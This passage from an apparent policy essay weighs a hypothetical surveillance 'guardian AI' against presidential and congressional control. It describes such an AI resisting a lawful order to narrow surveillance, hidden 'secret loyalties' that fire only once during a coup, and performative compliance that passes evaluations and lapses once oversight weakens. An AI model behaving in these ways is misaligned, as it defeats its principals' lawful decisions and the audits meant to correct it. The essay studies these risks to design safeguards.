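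The formula also shows why this is not enough. Officials back wasteful programmes because s, their own share of the cost, is close to zero. A guardian whose goals covered attacks but not privacy, money or liberty would act as if s were exactly zero. It would favour any measure that lowered the risk even slightly, and more surveillance nearly always does. It might also resist the president's order, even if it had no desire for power, because it would prevent fewer attacks with less data.

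Steve Omohundro made a related argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied to systems competing with rivals of about equal strength. His reply does not cover a guardian AI, because more data would help it meet its goals even if it had no rivals.

The operators still have all the incentives Glennon describes. If an attack follows the president's order, Congress will ask who approved the change, so the operators have reason to set a low threshold for suspicion and to train the guardian on examples that cautious officials have labelled. The guardian could learn the same caution from those examples, even if it has no fear of blame.

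A guardian AI that did not fear blame would also lack the fears that keep officials within the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that an AI agent designed only to do what its principal intends would not fear prison, a lost reputation or a congressional hearing. Threats to resign and leaks to the press have helped restrain the agencies' surveillance, and a guardian trained to be loyal would not make such threats or leak.

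### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand over such decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the machine is the safer driver.

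Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic, and the account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

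Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that neither efficiency nor security could justify a society giving up its legitimacy or its right to govern itself. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

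His positions are compatible if performing a task differs from governing people, but a guardian would do both. It would be performing a task when it spotted a suspicious order for laboratory equipment, and governing when it decided how much of everybody's correspondence to read to find such orders. The comparison with self-driving cars does not settle who should make that decision. Millions of car journeys produce accident statistics, while a guardian's value depends mostly on preventing catastrophes that have never happened. The passenger in a self-driving car also still chooses the destination. Under the principle Amodei stated in November, the president's lawful order should stand even if the guardian's forecasts are better than hers.

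### A president with complete control

A guardian that obeyed the president instantly would create the opposite danger. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse. They call AI agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal to their principals and treat the law only as something that might get those principals into trouble. A government staffed by AI henchmen would lose the safeguard of human refusal.

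*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI workers could be loyal to a single leader, that somebody could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. All three risks could apply to a guardian AI, because it would be secret, powerful and controlled by a small staff.

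Suppose the president wins and the guardian now follows presidential orders without delay. Four years later, her successor orders it to search the messages of judges, reporters and opposition candidates, and describes their plans as a threat to public safety. In 2025 and 2026 Trump had to remove dozens of officers to get a more obedient military, and several commanders still objected in writing. Her successor would have no such officers to remove, because the guardian would carry out the order itself. Fraenkel, who described Nazi Germany as a "dual state", observed that the regime's central power was deciding which cases were political. Ending double government in this way would give presidents a similar power, because they could decide what counted as a catastrophe.

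One answer is to make the guardian's powers easier to narrow than to widen. The record from Obama to Trump suggests that agencies are better at stopping a president from reducing the use of force than from increasing it, and this rule would help counter that tendency. But a president planning to seize power could abuse the rule by ordering the guardian to stop watching his own armed supporters. Any order to narrow surveillance should therefore be public and apply to everyone equally.

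### Remedies

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. An agent that had not been shown to follow the law reliably could not do certain jobs, much as a criminal record can keep a person out of the FBI. They think law is a more legitimate constraint than moral values chosen by a company. A law-following guardian would refuse to search the opposition's messages, and would refuse its operators' orders to keep reading messages after the president had lawfully ordered it to stop.

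If Congress had required the wider surveillance by statute, however, the guardian might have to refuse the president's order. That would be a dispute between two elected branches, which the courts or a new law could settle, and it would not be evidence of double government.

The harder problem is who decides what the law means. One suggestion is that the AI should predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. This is especially true of surveillance, where judges often dismiss lawsuits. The president can also interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an AI to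 reject such an interpretation.

If the guardian accepts the president's interpretation of the law, another secret memorandum like the one John Yoo wrote in 2001 would be enough to lift its restrictions. If it rejects that interpretation, software has overruled an elected president on a point of law that no judge has decided. A single judge could also gain enormous power if one ruling changed how every law-following AI system behaved. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

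Officials would also have to test whether a guardian obeyed the law, and the tests might not distinguish real obedience from pretense. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of performative compliance, in which an AI system appears to follow the law while people are evaluating it and then breaks it once oversight weakens.

Another remedy is to divide control among several bodies, such as the president, a congressional committee and a panel of judges. Suppose each body independently approves good changes 80% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time. The chance that either kind of change passes then depends heavily on how many approvals are required.

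| Approvals required | Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

With these numbers, it would make sense to require two approvals for narrowing the guardian's surveillance and all three for widening it. The president could then keep her promise if either Congress or the judges agreed with her. But the calculation holds only if the three bodies judge independently. If they all rely on the same briefing from the operators, they may be right or wrong together, and harmful changes would then pass 10% of the time under either rule. Party loyalty could have a similar effect, as it did when Republicans in Congress did not stop Trump's dismissals. Each body would need its own source of information, and probably its own AI adviser.

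Independent auditors could supply some of that information if they had access to the raw records and permission to run the guardian on their own test cases. In Bostrom's panopticon, both people and AI systems monitor the freedom officers. A president may remove watchdogs inside the executive branch, as Trump did, so much would depend on who employed the monitors. Congress could employ the auditors itself, and a president could not then dismiss them. It would also have to guarantee their security clearances by law. Otherwise a president could block an inquiry by refusing clearances, as Bush did.

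Audits work best for catching behaviour that happens often, such as flagging too many innocent people. A secret loyalty might show itself only once, on the day of a coup, and auditors could run thousands of tests without triggering it. They would probably have to examine the system's training as well as its behaviour to find it.

The last remedy is to let the guardian's authority expire unless Congress renews it. Goertzel's AI nanny also had a time limit, but it was to hand over to a more intelligent AI after at most 200 years, without requiring approval from voters or legislators. An expiry date may also not stop the activity it covers. When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, surveillance continued under existing orders.

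An expiry date that did stop the guardian could be worse, for the reason Romer and Rosenthal gave. Few legislators would vote to leave the country unprotected. Suppose the guardian's surveillance can be set anywhere from 0, where it is off, to 10, where it monitors everyone, and most members of Congress would prefer 3. If the guardian switches off without a renewal, they will accept any proposal up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. If the operators convince them that switching it off invites a catastrophe, they may accept 10.

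Congress could avoid this trap by deciding in advance that an expired guardian would keep running in a limited form. If it fell back to 2 on the same scale, most members would refuse anything above 4, and could do so without fearing an immediate catastrophe. The limited form would have to be good enough to stop the worst attacks, and Congress would need independent engineers to confirm this. With a two-year limit, every newly elected House would vote on the guardian, or a hundred times over the 200 years Goertzel had in mind.
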